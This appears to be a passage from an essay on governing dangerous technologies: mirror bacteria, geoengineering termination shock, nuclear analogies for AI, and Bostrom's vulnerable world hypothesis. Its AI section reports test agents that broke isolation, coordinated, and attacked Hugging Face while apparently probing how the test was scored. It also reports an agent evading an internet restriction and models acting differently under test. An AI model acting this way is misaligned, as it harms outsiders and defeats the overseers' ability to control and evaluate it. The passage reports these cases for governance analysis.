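Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. They would also forbid making complete mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins, and they suggest monitoring purchases of the ingredients. They want no new restrictions on most mirror molecules, which may work as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A failed mirror drug would harm a limited number of patients, and doctors could learn from the failure.

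The campaign to prevent mirror life has grown since then. KZ24 reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned about mirror cells in 2026, and that specialists held an international conference in Singapore on 28 September. In July, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) rejected the usual practice of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they appear. Its recommendations, which Homeland Security Newswire reprints under the same title, begin with scientific cooperation between the United States and other leading scientific countries, especially China. RAND advises against secrecy because the materials and skills already exist in many countries and secret work could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also calls for companies to screen orders for synthetic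 DNA and RNA.

Legal limits are less developed. On 20 July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk biology that restricts federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research on pathogens. The policy's documents also mention mirror organisms, according to the news outlet RBC-Ukraine. Jones Day (2026) notes that the policy calls for new legislation to stop such gain-of-function work at every American institution, whoever funds it. In the 1970s the NIH could influence most of the relevant scientists through their grants, but a privately funded laboratory could now ignore a rule that applies only to federal money.

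A ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, since Adamala and colleagues expect chemists to find other ways to make any useful molecules the bacteria might produce. That makes agreement easier than it was for nuclear control in 1946. RAND still worries that someone might reject the warning or imagine that mirror life would make a controllable weapon. The capability is probably 10 to 30 years away, so governments have time to agree on rules before any laboratory has an interest in continuing the work.

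### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering with stratospheric particles, which Baum treated as a gamble, has a natural precedent. In June 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about half a degree Celsius over the following year. This showed that such particles can cool the planet, but a single eruption can't show how decades of continuous injection would affect rainfall or ozone.

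The sudden warming that Baum feared if people stopped replacing the particles is called "termination shock". Suppose the particles hide 1°C of warming that greenhouse gases took half a century to build up. Most of it might return within ten or fifteen years, several times faster than the world is warming now. If the average particle stays up for about a year, the share left after t years is roughly

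e^(−t)

That is 92% after one month, 61% after six months and 14% after two years. A short interruption would therefore do little damage, as long as someone could restart the flights. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine made this argument in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018). They thought several countries with spare equipment could make a lasting interruption very unlikely.

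The spares would have to be safe from a common cause of failure, unlike the generators at Fukushima. Keeping spare aircraft in different countries would protect against an accident or a change of government in one of them, but less well against the war or pandemic in Baum's "double catastrophe".

How much a small trial would reveal depends on what people want to know. Releasing a few kilograms of particles could show how they clump together and react with ozone, but it could not show the effect on the climate, because global temperature varies from year to year anyway. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.1°C, and researchers compare n years with particles to n years without, the standard error of the difference is about

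0.1 × √(2/n)

The cooling has to be about twice this figure before researchers can be reasonably confident that it is real. Detecting cooling of 0.1°C would take about 8 years of each kind, and detecting 0.02°C would take about 200. Cooling of 0.5°C would show up within a year. These estimates assume that the years are independent and that researchers can subtract the warming trend. Rainfall in a single region varies far more, so its response would take longer to detect. Alan Robock and colleagues concluded in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody could test the climate's response without near-full deployment.

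Even the smallest trials have met resistance. In 2021 a Harvard team postponed a balloon flight in Sweden that would have tested only equipment and released nothing, after objections from the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Opponents feared that small experiments would make deployment seem normal. The university cancelled the project in 2024. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on climate cooling, including a few small outdoor experiments.

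A government could instead start with a little cooling and increase it slowly, which would allow some learning by trial and error. Stopping would be safe in the early years, when the particles would hide little warming, but would become more dangerous if emissions continued and the particles hid more each year. A limit on the hidden warming would keep the worst failure survivable, much as a limit on reactor size once allowed engineers to rely on the containment building, but no international body has the authority to set such a limit. Countries tried and failed to agree on a resolution about solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024. A country that suffered a drought during the trial would probably blame the particles, and scientists might need decades to say whether it was right.

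### An AI incident and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that act on a computer to complete a task) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, also investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

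People survived this failure, and outside investigators published their findings within seven weeks, whereas the public waited more than twenty years for Sandia's history of weapon safety. Detection went less well, because the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own test. The incident also showed that an AI system can harm outsiders before its developer decides whether to release it.

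OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got round a restriction on internet access. The consequences seem to have been much smaller, but OpenAI had resumed training before correcting the general fault. It stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools, and would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

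In September OpenAI also proposed that developers be required to make a safety case before a training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear sites, and extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The method suits AI because it requires developers to explain why a system is safe without waiting for it to fail.

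A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the engineers who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe and missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. An AI developer under commercial pressure could easily do the same. The evidence in an AI safety case may also mislead if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, a problem that arose in the dispute over the "first critical try".

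A safety case would be more useful if a strict reviewer could reject it. A nuclear regulator has that power, but no American agency licenses AI training runs. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These arrangements resemble the nuclear industry's own inspections of American reactors, except that the AI arrangements have no government regulator behind them.

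### Where the nuclear comparison with AI breaks down

Many proposals for governing AI, such as an "IAEA for AI", copy nuclear institutions. Hatz found that most studies of that idea stress its limits. One limit is that software has no equivalent of the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, which are hard to make and give off detectable radiation. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that AI models spread easily once someone releases their "weights", the numbers a model learned in training.

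Advanced computer chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of them, and only a few companies can make them. Some of the works in Hatz's review therefore propose tracking chips, and one argues that this could make an AI treaty no harder to verify than past nuclear treaties. But inspectors can't find chips by their radiation, and controlling chips does little once someone has copied a trained model's weights, which are most of what a thief needs. A thief who copied a bomb design would still have to obtain plutonium.

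AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Some American reactor operators waited up to twelve years after Three Mile Island for realistic simulators. AI developers release major models every few months, so a lesson that took twelve years to apply would come many model generations too late. Makrehchi doubts that traditional treaties can keep up.

The third difference is that governments built and owned the first bombs, while private companies lead AI development and compete for customers and investors. Governments also shared an understanding of nuclear danger after Hiroshima, but they still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

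Hatz thinks the comparison remains useful because a failed parallel can be a warning. The Manhattan Project had extraordinary security, yet Soviet spies obtained its main ideas, so one reviewed study concludes that a leading AI company shouldn't plan to leave its safety research until the last moment, since rivals would soon catch up. Another study, on sharing safety technology with rivals, found that sharing complex devices requires countries to reveal more about their own systems and so to trust each other more. A third used a model of technology races to show that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

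### Whether AI is an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. An invention takes time to become a useful product, and organisations take longer to reorganise around it. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find faults and write rules.

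Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Much of the defence would be in the systems that attackers target. An AI model that writes an email often can't tell whether it is helping with marketing or fraud, but a mail filter or a bank can look for signs of fraud whichever model wrote the message. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because a fault in one company's model could then affect everyone. Bostrom and others who fear superintelligence often favour such restrictions.

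The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI quickly, even for sensitive work, and that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up their own development. Later that year, members of both camps jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI far more capable than present systems would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when such systems will arrive.

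The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. Slow adoption by businesses offered no protection, because the agents did the damage during their developer's own test. But Hugging Face detected the attack and continued to operate, which is what resilience should achieve.

Resilience depends on people surviving a failure and recovering from it, so it is a good strategy for fraud, hacking and most accidents, which will make up nearly all of AI's failures. It would also help prevent some larger disasters, since a rogue AI system would have more trouble taking over a well-defended computer network. Resilience is enough on its own only if terminal failures are impossible or too unlikely to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests partly on their doubt that AI systems could become powerful enough to cause such a failure.

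### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make, perhaps from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept them from every angry or deranged person. Suppose each actor who could destroy civilisation had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. With N such actors acting independently, the yearly chance of destruction would be

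1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

If each actor able to cause a catastrophe has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 110,000 for nine actors, the number of nuclear-armed states today, and 63% for a million actors. The physics of uranium kept the number of such actors small, and Bostrom thinks this was luck.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if invention continues, people will eventually invent a technology that makes devastation extremely likely unless they change how the world is governed. At present, police can't reliably prevent crimes by individuals, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. Bostrom argues that a vulnerable world would need much stronger powers to do both. To show how far this might go, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers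 intervene when software detects a forbidden act. He doesn't claim to know that the world is vulnerable, and he recognises that such a system could be terribly abused.

Critics think the system could itself be a global disaster. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian governments weakened partly because their subjects and leaders could see that other countries were doing better. A world government would have no such rival, and surveillance would make it harder to overthrow. His considered guess was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. A tyranny that permanently crippled humanity would also be terminal in Bostrom's own scheme.

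A single global authority's mistakes would affect every country, whereas separate countries can make different mistakes and copy whatever works. The authority's officials would also have a strong reason to describe any opposition as a threat to human survival, and secrecy would make that claim hard to check. American weapons officials delayed repairs to known safety flaws for years under much weaker secrecy than such an authority would have.

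The Acheson-Lilienthal Report suggests narrower controls, on materials and facilities but not on ordinary people. Similar controls might work for mirror bacteria, because making them would require unusual ingredients that few suppliers sell. Controls on advanced chips could partly serve the same purpose for AI, at least until the same work requires less hardware. Bostrom's home-made bomb would leave governments no materials or facilities to control, so they could only monitor people.
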